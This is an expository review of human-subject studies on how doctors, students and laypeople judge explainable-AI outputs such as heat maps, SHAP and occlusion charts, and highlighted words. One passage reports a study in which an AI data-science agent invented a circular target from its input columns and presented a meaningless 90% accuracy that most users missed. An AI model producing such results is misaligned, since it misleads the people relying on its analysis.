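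## Doctors and computer science students judging the same heat maps

The clinicians who rated explanations of hospital notes all had medical training, and nobody told them how faithful each explanation was. Their ratings therefore don't show how they would have judged an explanation they knew was unfaithful, or how people without medical training would have judged the same explanations. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, using images instead of text. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to judge the same heat maps, which varied in faithfulness and plausibility.

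### Butterflies and chest X-rays

Participants worked through three tasks, each a choice between two classes:

- Male or female monarch butterfly. Males have black spots on the hindwings and thinner veins. The researchers taught this to the students but not to the doctors.
- Monarch or viceroy butterfly. Viceroys have a horizontal line across the hindwings. The researchers taught this to everyone.
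- Lobar pneumonia or pneumothorax on a chest X-ray. Pneumonia, an infection, whitens a lobe of the lung, while a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, leaves a darker region. The researchers taught this to nobody, since doctors should know it from medical school.

The X-ray task alone would have shown little about whether knowledge of the subject drives people's judgements of heat maps. Doctors and computer science students also differ in many other ways, including how well they know machine learning, and any of these could affect their judgements. In the male-or-female task, however, only the students had the relevant knowledge. If subject knowledge drives the judgements, the difference between the two groups should reverse in that task.

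Each task had four images. For each one, participants classified the image themselves, then saw a heat map for a model's prediction with a faithfulness score beside it. They then imagined advising a company or regulator on whether to recommend the model. Han and colleagues scored the answers on a trust scale from −2 (reject) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (recommend), with −1 and 1 for the mild versions. They told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

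The models were fictional. The researchers drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator, highlighting either the part of the image that separates the two classes or an irrelevant part, and gave each one an extreme score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. The last column below shows what a careful expert could infer from each combination of heat map and score.

| Coloured region | Score | Kind of explanation | What it implies about the model |
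|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | High | Faithful, plausible | It uses the right part of the image |
| Irrelevant | High | Faithful, implausible | It uses the wrong part, a reason to reject it |
| Relevant | Low | Unfaithful, plausible | Very little, because the map does not describe the model |
| Irrelevant | Low | Unfaithful, implausible | Very little, for the same reason |

### The faithfulness score

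Han and colleagues' measure, the F-score, builds on the idea behind LIME. It is the share of altered copies of the input on which the simple weighted sum matches the model's output within a tolerance the researcher chooses.

That choice can matter a great deal. In the invented note with "no troponin rise", LIME had four versions of the phrase to fit. When all four have equal weight, the best-fitting sum differs from the model's risk by 0.0625 on each, so the F-score is 0 with a tolerance of 0.05 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.10. When the version with both parts missing has almost no weight, the sum matches the other three exactly and is off by 0.25 on the fourth, so the F-score is 0.75 with either tolerance.

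Participants never had to deal with this, because the scores were invented and extreme, and the researchers had explained beforehand how to read them. The name may still have caused confusion. Computer scientists already use "F-score" for a measure of a classifier's accuracy, and a student who had that meaning in mind would have taken 0.95 to mean that the model was accurate.

### Trust in plausible heat maps

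In the X-ray task, doctors trusted a model much more when the heat map covered the diseased part of the lung than when it covered an irrelevant region. The difference was 1.81 points when the F-score was high and 1.11 when it was low. For students, the differences were 0.23 and 0.

The full set of averages has the same pattern. The two middle columns show the effect of a plausible map, and the last two show the effect of a high F-score.

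| Group and task | Plausible minus implausible, high score | Plausible minus implausible, low score | High minus low score, plausible map | High minus low score, implausible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, male or female (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, male or female (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
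| Students, monarch or viceroy (taught) | 1.63 | 1.47 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Doctors, monarch or viceroy (taught) | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |

Students who had just learned about the black spots responded to plausible butterfly maps much as doctors responded to plausible X-ray maps, while doctors who had not learned about the spots barely responded to the butterfly maps. So the effect does not depend on a medical career or professional pride, since one rule learned a few minutes earlier was enough to produce it. A background in computer science did not prevent it either. The students in the viceroy task favored plausible maps that had low scores more than any other group did. They may have felt that the researchers wanted them to use what they had just learned, but that cannot explain the doctors' X-ray results, because nobody had taught the doctors anything for that task.

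These results are solid, though the paper has some inconsistencies in its statistics. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36 to allow for results that arise by chance. That gives about 0.0014, but they print 0.0001. At the printed threshold, three of the eight plausibility results for people with the relevant knowledge would not be significant, though the paper counts them as such. They also report the same test statistics (5.78 and 4.50) for the doctors' plausibility differences in the X-ray and viceroy tasks, although the averages differ, so one pair may be a copying error. Still, a direct comparison of the two groups supports the results. Doctors trusted the model behind a faithful, plausible X-ray map 0.90 points more than students did, and the model behind an unfaithful, implausible one 0.55 points less. Both differences were significant.

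### The case that laypeople rely on faithfulness

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the X-ray task, a high F-score raised students' trust by 0.32 with a plausible map and 0.09 with an implausible one. Neither difference was significant, even at the ordinary threshold of 0.05. Among the untaught doctors in the male-or-female task, a high score raised trust by 0.80 when the map was implausible, with a p-value of 0.00077 (the chance of a difference at least that large if the score had no effect). This is the only significant result that supports the conclusion, and it is significant only if the threshold is 0.0014 rather than the printed 0.0001.

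The doctors' X-ray judgments make the conclusion even harder to accept. When the map was plausible, a high faithfulness score raised their trust by 0.82, compared with 0.32 for the students. The doctors' increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0026). The results suggest, if anything, that the doctors relied on faithfulness more than the students did in this task.

It is also unclear who counted as a layperson. Han and colleagues write that they kept only laypeople who had classified all four images wrongly. Someone who guesses between two answers will get all four wrong one time in 16, so only one or two of the 22 people should have remained. But their appendix says that 18 students remained for the X-rays and 20 doctors for the male-or-female task. Perhaps they instead dropped people who got everything right.

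The participants' comments support the idea. One student used the F-score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". A doctor called recognising the disease and seeing the heat map "more important than any F value stats". Some students seem to have relied on the score, but the group as a whole probably did so only weakly.

Even if laypeople did rely on the faithfulness score, Han and colleagues are generous to say that they "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness". Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, and participants had to decide whether to recommend the model. A score of 0.95 means that the map describes the model well. If the map highlights the wrong part of the wing, a high score is evidence against the model, and a person who can't tell the right part from the wrong part can't know whether the score counts for or against it. The untaught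 doctors added 0.80 points of trust for a high score in the case where it should have counted against the model. One can defend them on the ground that a company might prefer a model with a reliable explanation, whatever the explanation reveals, but then they were judging the explanation and not the model.

### Where the experts went wrong

The experts' preference for plausible maps was only partly a mistake. When the score is high, the map shows what the model used, so a sensible expert should produce a large gap between plausible and implausible maps, as the doctors did (1.81). When the score is near zero, the map hardly describes the model, so where its highlights fall should make little difference. The doctors' gap of 1.11 in that case shows bias.

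Even here, the doctors' judgement is partly excusable. A patch of colour exactly over the pneumonia seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and a doctor might reasonably trust that match over an unfamiliar number. With real heat maps, that trust can be misplaced, because a method may colour a striking part of an image whether or not the model used it.

The experts also failed to see that faithfulness made an implausible map worse, although they saw that such a map was bad. A faithful map of a model that uses the wrong part of the lung is more worrying than an uninformative map, so trust in implausible maps should have fallen when the faithfulness score rose. Among doctors judging X-rays, trust rose by 0.11. It fell only among students in the viceroy task, by a negligible 0.11.

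Outside this experiment, explanations rarely come with a faithfulness score. Han and colleagues had to devise one because they knew of no single number that ordinary users could interpret. Without such a score, a layperson has nothing to judge an X-ray heat map by. An expert can still judge whether the heat map is plausible, and will probably use that judgment to decide both whether the model is good and whether the explanation is faithful to it.

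How well this applies to text depends on the words. A drawn heat map is either on the right spot or off it, while a highlighted note may have ten coloured words, some sensible and some not, with separate colours for raising and lowering the risk. Laypeople can also question some highlighted words, such as "and", but with "troponin" they are in much the same position as a computer science student judging a heat map of a lung.

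### Experts who test explanations by plausibility

Radiologists seem to regard plausibility as the purpose of an explanation. In a survey, *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), they defined explainability as a model's ability to focus on clinically relevant features of an image. By that definition, a model that relies on a scanner label is not explainable even if its heat map accurately highlights the label, though this is what a hospital would most need to know about the model. Researchers also encourage judging explanations by plausibility when they score heat maps on overlap with regions that radiologists have marked. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses this kind of score and correctly calls it plausibility.

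Experts do judge heat maps by their plausibility, and often find fault with them. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who interpret X-rays disagreed with an AI system's heat maps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly only 22.2% of the time. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which concerns a group of muscle-wasting diseases, seven radiologists complained that the heat maps were too broad or in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned that way. They may have been right, but the maps alone cannot justify their distrust. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and a radiologist cannot tell which from plausibility alone.

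Domain knowledge can also make experts reject something true. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that kidney specialists and obstetricians learned from disagreeing with an AI system only when its reasons were clinically plausible, and dismissed other reasons as artefacts. This is usually sensible because artefacts are common, but a clinician who always does it can never learn from a model anything that medicine does not already accept.

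Plausibility may have a weaker effect with real explanations than the 1.81 points suggest. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians trusted an AI diagnosis more when its reasons overlapped with their own, but the correlation was only 0.087, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Real explanations usually overlap partly with an expert's reasons, whereas Han and colleagues drew theirs to be entirely right or entirely wrong. Explanations in an expert's own terms can also improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, such explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of assistance without explanations.

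Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, used bird identification to study what happens to an expert's answer when a wrong prediction comes with a convincing explanation, which none of the studies above shows. They used a short test to sort 136 people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named 12 birds from photographs, and after each one saw an AI system's answer with an explanation and could change their mind. The explanation was a sentence about the bird's features for some participants and three example photographs that the system treated as most similar for others. Half the AI answers were wrong.

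The important cases are those in which the participant was right and the AI was wrong. When all three photographs showed the species that the AI had wrongly named, experts kept their own correct answer only 29% of the time, compared with 57% when the photographs did not match the AI's answer. Non-experts showed no such difference. A birder can see that all three photographs show the warbler the AI named, so the explanation seems consistent and can mislead them, whereas a beginner can't tell whether the photographs match the AI's answer.

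The finding is limited because it comes from 42 experts who saw three birds of each kind, and it counts only the birds they had first named correctly. It did not appear with written explanations, where experts kept their answers slightly more often when the sentence fitted the wrong species. Experts still did much better than non-experts overall, and they did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone.

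### Errors in an unfamiliar script

Two earlier studies suggest that laypeople have a different problem with wrong predictions. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested each participant as both an expert and a layperson within about half an hour. They showed 96 English speakers a network's classifications of handwritten digits, some in the familiar 0 to 9 and some in Kannada, a script from southern India. Every classification came with three similar digits from the training data as an explanation. Participants rated whether the classification was correct and how helpful the examples were.

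People nearly always recognised correct classifications with familiar digits, and did so 90% of the time with Kannada digits. They identified 77% of the network's errors with familiar digits but only 43% with Kannada digits. These percentages exclude undecided ratings, so people who made a judgement about a Kannada error accepted it more often than they caught it. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script and trusted the system about equally with both.

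Before each set, participants saw a standard image of every digit with its label, which in effect gave them a glossary. But they lacked the sense, which readers of a script develop over years, of how far a handwritten digit can stray from the standard shape before it becomes a different digit. A medical dictionary leaves the same gap, because it does not teach a layperson how large a rise in troponin is alarming.

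The examples seemed helpful even to people who failed to benefit from them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the explanations of Kannada errors an average helpfulness of 3.71, compared with 3.49 for errors in familiar digits. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment cannot show this because every participant saw explanations. They cite an earlier experiment, with familiar digits only, in which people who saw such examples judged errors less harshly than people who did not.

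*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) did include a group that saw no explanations. Wang and Yin asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of people had said they knew more about reoffending than about tree cover. Each participant made 32 predictions, saw a model's prediction each time and could then revise their own. The other groups saw one of four kinds of explanation: the importance of each feature, its contribution to the prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual (a change to the case that would have altered the prediction).

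They judged each kind of explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. In the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. *Are Explanations Helpful?* found that in the reoffending task, feature contributions, the kind closest to a highlighted note, met more of the three aims than the other kinds. A later journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that this held even for a more complex model.

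This fits the troponin example. Most people can make sense of a score attached to "previous convictions", but a score attached to a soil type means nothing to someone who doesn't know which trees grow there. However, the participants who "knew more" about reoffending were members of the public with opinions about crime, not criminologists, and some of those opinions may be wrong. The two tasks also differ in ways other than familiarity. Wang and Yin therefore measured something closer to the effect of feeling familiar with a subject than the effect of expertise in it.

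Giving people the domain knowledge they lack can change their decisions. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts chose investments with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who also received notes on why each factor matters made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less.

### Expertise that people do not use

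People with the right knowledge do not always apply it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 professionals at a technology company used an AI agent for a data-science task. The study measured comprehension with questions about what the participants and the agent had just built, but it involved no heat maps or highlights.

The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data contained no record of who had left, and the instructions said so. Working on its own, the agent made up a substitute measure of leaving from columns such as those describing work habits, then predicted it from the same columns. Its accuracy of over 90% was therefore meaningless. Similarly, a heat map can line up neatly with the pneumonia but have no connection with the model.

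The eight participants with more data-science experience scored an average of 51% on the comprehension questions, and the novices averaged 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and no novice scored above 60%. Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise raised the highest level of understanding participants reached but not the lowest. The lowest-scoring experts had mostly delegated the work. One of them gave it to several subagents, looked at none of the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reading the result. Across the whole group, people who made more of the decisions themselves understood more but finished less of the task.

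Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 had a model with the circular flaw. None of those 11 had noticed it, though four of them were experts. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, and that caution is necessary because their 20 participants came from one company and rated their own expertise. Still, there was a similar pattern in Han and colleagues' study, where the doctors also had what they needed to discount an unfaithful map, since the F-score was right beside it.

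Later in the session, participants checked a finished analysis without AI help. The analysis presented correlations of about −0.005, which are effectively zero, as real negative relationships. None of the 20 participants noticed this error.

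## The public and medical students reading a cancer-risk explanation

People who rate an explanation as clear are rarely tested on whether they understood it. The clinicians who compared explanations of hospital notes only gave their opinions, and Han and colleagues asked about trust. Rago and colleagues recorded both how well readers felt they understood an explanation and whether they could answer questions about it correctly, which is a stricter standard. They did this in two studies of a cancer-risk calculator called QCancer, one with members of the public and one with medical students. QCancer uses 15 facts about a patient rather than a written note, so these studies provide evidence about charts and short sentences, not highlighted text.

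The studies followed disappointing results with family doctors. In earlier research that Rago and colleagues describe, doctors who saw QCancer's estimate became more or less inclined to refer the patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. A later study added a chart showing how much each factor contributed to the estimate. Adding the chart did not increase the doctors' trust in the calculator or their use of it, and the researchers suspected that the doctors had found the chart hard to understand.

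### Three displays of one risk

Participants read about fictitious patients who might have cancer of the stomach or gullet. One of them, Joyce Acorn, is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day, and has indigestion, a poor appetite and growing difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk at 31.9%. Participants then saw the six factors with the largest scores in one of three displays:

- SHAP chart: a bar for each factor, showing its effect averaged over combinations of the other factors.
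- Occlusion chart: a bar for each factor, showing how the risk would change if that factor alone went back to its baseline value.
- Occlusion text: the same numbers as sentences, such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)".

Everyone saw the SHAP chart. Half of each group compared it with the occlusion chart and half with the occlusion text, each time for one high-risk and one low-risk patient. A short note above every display explained what the percentages meant. The study did not include a SHAP text because Rago and colleagues saw no way to explain SHAP's averaging in simple sentences without misrepresenting it.

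The first version of the paper covers 99 members of the public, recruited online, and the 2025 revision covers 94. The other group was 69 medical students at British universities, with an average age of 22. Most people in both groups had never heard of medical algorithms like this one, but 41% of the students had at least heard of them, compared with 14% of the public.

### What the percentage means

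After rating each explanation, participants went to a new page and chose the best description of a factor's percentage from four options.

| Option, in shortened form | Correct for |
|---|---|
| The change in predicted risk when the factor returns to its baseline value | Occlusion |
| A representative importance of the factor, based on different combinations of the other factors | SHAP |
| The portion of the predicted risk associated with the factor | Neither |
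| The average predicted risk for a patient with this value | Neither |

Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. The public did not reliably do better than that with either method, and the students did so only with occlusion. The students' advantage with occlusion is uncertain, since a direct comparison found no evidence that people recognised one definition better than the other.

Rago and colleagues suggest that the test may have been too hard. But participants had just been shown a note above the occlusion displays that described the percentage in almost the same words as the correct option. Many of them evidently skipped the note or did not take it in.

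The SHAP question is less fair than the occlusion question. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline patient's, and the note above the chart said that the factors contribute to this difference. A participant who understood this could reasonably choose "the portion of the predicted risk" and get no credit. With occlusion, the same option is plainly wrong because Joyce's six scores add up to 108 percentage points. The low SHAP results may understate what people understood.

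The occlusion question has the opposite weakness, because a person can pick the right option and still misread the number. In ordinary English, "increased this risk by 30.793%" could mean that the swallowing problem raised Joyce's risk by about a third, from roughly 24%. But the 30.793 are percentage points, so the calculator's figure for her risk without the problem is 1.1%. Both readings describe a change in predicted risk, so the question doesn't show which one a person used.

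### Felt comprehension and trust

Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, on scales from 0 to 10. Occlusion scored higher than SHAP on both. When Rago and colleagues compared the three displays separately, however, only the occlusion text scored clearly higher than the SHAP chart on self-rated understanding. The occlusion chart showed the same numbers as the text, so participants may simply have preferred sentences to bars.

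A SHAP explanation in words would help to settle this. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a system that adds text from a language model to a SHAP chart. Laypeople felt they understood more when the chart came with general text, and more still when the text was tailored to the context. Subject experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. The paper attributes this to their ability to interpret SHAP directly, which it did not test. The medical students' results with QCancer give some reason to doubt that explanation, because their training did not reliably help them recognise what a SHAP percentage was.

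The public also trusted the occlusion text more than the SHAP chart. The students showed no clear difference in trust between the two. According to the first version of the paper, the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart.

A larger difference between the groups appeared in a question that Rago and colleagues included only to check that people were paying attention. It asked which factor was the most important according to the explanation. The first version of the paper gives these percentages of correct answers:

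| Display | Public, high-risk patient | Students, high-risk patient | Public, low-risk patient | Students, low-risk patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 80.8% | 92.8% | 45.5% | 69.6% |
| Occlusion chart | 85.1% | 84.4% | 57.4% | 87.5% |
| Occlusion text | 88.5% | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.2% |

With low-risk patients, the students did much better than the public on both charts, but no better on the text. All the low-risk charts used the same scale, which made some bars very short and hard to compare, especially in the SHAP charts. Answering the question required only finding the longest bar, not medical knowledge, so the students probably did better because they had more practice with graphs or read more carefully, though Rago and colleagues did not measure either.

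About 90% of the public could name the top factor when they had the text, but as a group they could not reliably say what its number meant. Knowing which factor comes first is enough for some purposes, such as deciding what to ask a doctor about, but not for judging how much the factor matters.

### Knowing medicine and knowing the score

Joyce's weight shows how a lack of medical knowledge differs from a lack of knowledge about the explanation method. Her body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height, is 30.6, and according to the occlusion text this lowered her risk by about 2.2 points relative to a BMI of 25. Someone who understands occlusion but not medicine can tell that the calculator would give Joyce a higher risk if she were thinner, but not whether that is sensible. A doctor may suspect a link with the weight loss that cancers of the gullet and stomach often cause, and would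 certainly not advise her to put on weight. But a doctor who does not know what the score measures could still mistake the 2.2 points for the average benefit of a high BMI across all patients.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and a specialist in internal medicine, some of whom had very little technical knowledge. The participants looked at explanations of a model that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to get much worse. Twelve of the 15 liked the SHAP chart best, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction.

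All of them interpreted these blood values routinely at work. One cardiologist said they would have expected NT-proBNP, a substance that a strained heart releases, to matter most. Another said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Seven participants found something about the SHAP values unclear, although the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. Most called the chart intuitive after a little more help.

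Haas and colleagues note that few participants asked for details about what SHAP values were, and suggest that clinicians may not need much technical instruction. But participants may also have asked little because they wrongly believed they understood the values, and the interviews didn't test their understanding. Ten participants said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical view of the case, and readers can easily mistake agreeing with an explanation for understanding it. Nine responded positively when asked what the chart showed about the accuracy of the prediction. A SHAP chart doesn't show how often the model is right, though a strange-looking one can give a doctor reason to check.

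The interviews also included a table of counterfactuals, each row showing a different set of blood values that would lower the predicted risk. Six participants mistook the rows for one patient's measurements over time, perhaps because cardiologists routinely follow blood values from one test to the next. But their experience also protected them from the worse mistake of treating the patient based on the table. One cardiologist warned that it might prompt somebody to give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment. A layperson could quickly learn to read the rows correctly but would still not know that a transfusion was wrong.

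Other clinicians also feel that they understand attribution well. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, they agreed more strongly that explanations had improved their understanding of a model when the explanations used attribution (0.74 on average) than when they used counterfactuals (0.55) or rules (0.52). However, the QCancer results show that such self-reports are weak evidence of actual understanding.

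### Conclusions that the scores do not support

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, examined what people infer from a score, which the QCancer test did not. They studied 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused any of the misreadings.

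For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation showed. For example, a bar chart of how important each factor was to the model overall might come with the statement that glucose was the most important. The other was about something the explanation did not show, such as whether a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The right answer to that one was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much these factors mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk.

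With the importance chart, 68% judged the first kind of statement correctly. For the second kind, which concerned information the chart left out, the regression results imply that only about 20% did, below the 33% expected from guessing. People who wrongly supplied an answer were more confident than those who recognised that the information was missing.

Counterfactuals showed the opposite pattern. Only 53% of participants understood what they showed, but 39% recognised what could not be concluded from them, the best result of the four. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to over-interpret. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from four kinds of explanation, each tested with different questions, and some questions may have been more likely than others to lead people to over-interpret.

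In the BMI example, people may also have combined the chart with general knowledge. Many have heard that being overweight is linked to diabetes, so if the chart shows that BMI matters, "true" is a natural reply. That reply may even describe the model correctly, but it still counts as an error because the instructions asked for a judgement based on the explanation. A person who had never heard of the link might have found it easier to answer "cannot infer".

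These bars showed no direction and described the model as a whole, whereas a highlight describes one document and often uses separate colours for raising and lowering the output. When direction is shown, it can be misread in another way. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used the sign and size of a factor's current contribution to judge which way they should change it. A reader who did this with Joyce's explanation would conclude that because her BMI of 30.6 lowers her risk, a BMI of 35 would lower it further. The occlusion score only compares 30.6 with 25, so it doesn't show the effect of a BMI of 35.

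People with technical training make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers, including that a factor caused the prediction, or that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. Standard attribution methods support neither claim without strong extra assumptions. A layperson who thinks that treating Joyce's swallowing problem would remove most of her cancer risk therefore makes two mistakes. They confuse a symptom with a cause, which a doctor would not do, and they misread the score, as some researchers do.

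### Highlighted words and their neighbours

Colouring words in a sentence creates a problem that bar charts do not have, because people read words together. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 online workers to look at 150 sentences from Wikipedia with coloured words. They told the participants that a model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Colour strength was random for 64 participants and came from SHAP for the other 36.

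With random colours, people's rating of a word depended partly on the colour of the word to its left, although only the word's own colour should matter if highlights are read as intended. When the two words formed a common phrase, such as "New York", and the rated word had a medium colour, a strongly coloured left neighbour made the rated word seem more important and a pale one made it seem less important. When the words did not form a phrase, the effect was reversed. With SHAP colours, the researchers again found both effects, but this time they came from the word to the right within a phrase.

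The change of side makes the effect hard to predict in any particular document. The effects also look small compared with that of the word's own colour, and two of the three significant results for neighbours in the random-colour experiment only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Jacovi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that such influences exist among online workers reading English, and do not claim that they occur everywhere.

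The participants also may not have been wrong. If "New" matters to a model, it is reasonable to suppose that "York" matters as part of the same name. The words in the invented phrase "no troponin rise" also had a joint effect that separate word scores could not show. The participants may have been correcting for a fault in the display, though they had no information on how the model treated the phrase.

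A doctor reads "ejection fraction" (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) as a single measurement, while a layperson may see a technical word followed by one from school arithmetic. If recognising a phrase changes how people read its colours, doctors and laypeople would get different impressions from identical highlighting. Nobody has tested this. Jacovi and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that people tend to rate longer words as more important. Medical terms are often long, so laypeople might give them more weight than their colour warrants.

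### A diabetes-risk tool that people could adjust

The evidence so far suggests that people overestimate their understanding, but Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) report the opposite in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*. They gave 15 people, most with a background in science or technology, an interactive tool that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes. It showed a sample patient's risk, the population average and a chart of the factors behind the prediction. Participants imagined the data were their own and could change the age, weight and smoking status to see how the risk changed.

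Participants rated their understanding of each part from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored their actual understanding from interviews. Of the nine people with complete scores, six scored higher than their own rating on the main display, and eight did so on the adjustable inputs. One person scored far lower than their own rating on both.

These figures don't show that the participants underestimated themselves, because a confidence rating of 3 need not equal a researcher's mark of 3 for an answer. Lenient marking alone could produce the gap. The questions were also easier than those in the studies by Rago and Xuan, because interviewees could explain a chart in their own words instead of choosing between four careful definitions.

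The comments are more informative than the scores. One participant did not know that "T2D" was the tool's abbreviation for type 2 diabetes. Another could not tell whether the percentage was a risk over ten years, a lifetime or some other period. The second problem is unrelated to medical vocabulary. A doctor would also have had to ask, because nobody can judge whether 20% is alarming without knowing the period.

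Several participants lost trust when the tool contradicted what they believed. One saw the risk rise as weight fell, and another saw that smoking had no effect. Their scepticism was partly justified, because the tool kept values such as cholesterol fixed when the weight changed. This can produce patients unlike any in the model's training data, and Ngai and colleagues warn that predictions for such patients are unreliable. The participants could not have known this, but their everyday beliefs about weight and smoking led them to suspect a problem. They would not have noticed an odd result about a genetic marker.

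Laypeople's reactions also depend on the disease. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) found that trust in the app differed between diseases whether or not the app explained how each input had influenced its answer. Part of the variation therefore probably comes from what people already know or fear about an illness.

### The missing test on clinical notes

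As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people without medical training read word highlights on clinical notes and then answered questions about them. Hou and Wang asked clinicians about highlighted admission notes, and Carvallo and colleagues had medical experts use highlighted abstracts. Laypeople have read Wikipedia sentences with coloured words, and clinical notes with other kinds of help.

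People very likely also have trouble understanding what the scores mean in a highlighted note. QCancer's displays gave every factor a number, a baseline and a written explanation of how to read it, yet most people still could not reliably identify what the number represented. A highlighted note often gives them only shades of colour. The difficulty with very short bars does not carry over directly, but pale shades may be just as hard to compare.

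A lack of medical knowledge should be a bigger obstacle with clinical notes than it was with QCancer, whose main factors for Joyce included age, smoking and indigestion. In *MedJEx* (2022), people answered multiple-choice questions about passages from health records. Definitions of the medical terms raised the average score from 65% to 73% among patients at a local hospital, and from 76% to 83% among online workers. Even with definitions, the hospital patients got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and they weren't also being asked to interpret a model.

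Tidy, invented cases may also make reading look easier than it is. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (2024), people who read notes without help scored 0.62 out of 1 on what the patient should do next when the notes were synthetic, and 0.45 when they were real. Joyce Acorn's case is much closer to the synthetic notes.

*Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (2023) tested in a small pilot whether a few words could help novices tell benign from malignant cases in medical images. The novices tried once, then again after seeing the three words that an AI system associated most strongly with each class. With the words, they did better than chance on melanoma, a skin cancer, but not on breast masses. They had, however, already practised once before seeing the words. The results may differ because a beginner can match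 a description of a mole to a photograph, while a breast scan is hard to make out even when the beginner knows the right word.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) showed online workers only the highest-scoring words of a text and asked them to guess its category, with randomly chosen words for comparison. Researchers could give nurses and laypeople the top words from admission notes and ask both groups which outcome the model had predicted. If nurses guessed correctly from "intubated" and laypeople did not, the difference would directly measure what medical knowledge adds. To find out whether highlights mislead people, the researchers would also need to show whole notes, include wrong predictions, and give some participants no highlights.

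## Human rights cases: highlighted passages that lawyers could not use

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a lawyer whether passages highlighted in European Court of Human Rights cases were good enough reasons for a model's prediction.

The Court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Many concern Article 6, the right to a fair trial, or Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life and the home. Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a transformer pretrained on legal texts, to predict whether the Court had found a violation. The model processes 512 tokens at a time and the cases average about 4,300, so the software splits each case into chunks and combines the results.

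The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.77. Half the cases involved a violation, so guessing would give about 0.5. The model did better on Article 8 (0.83) than on Article 6 (0.76), perhaps because fair-trial cases involve complicated procedure.

### MaRC and ISR

A single word rarely states a legal reason, so the researchers used two methods that extract passages as rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, describe the first, MaRC. It gives every word a dial λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the word with a meaningless filler accordingly:

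$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,b$$

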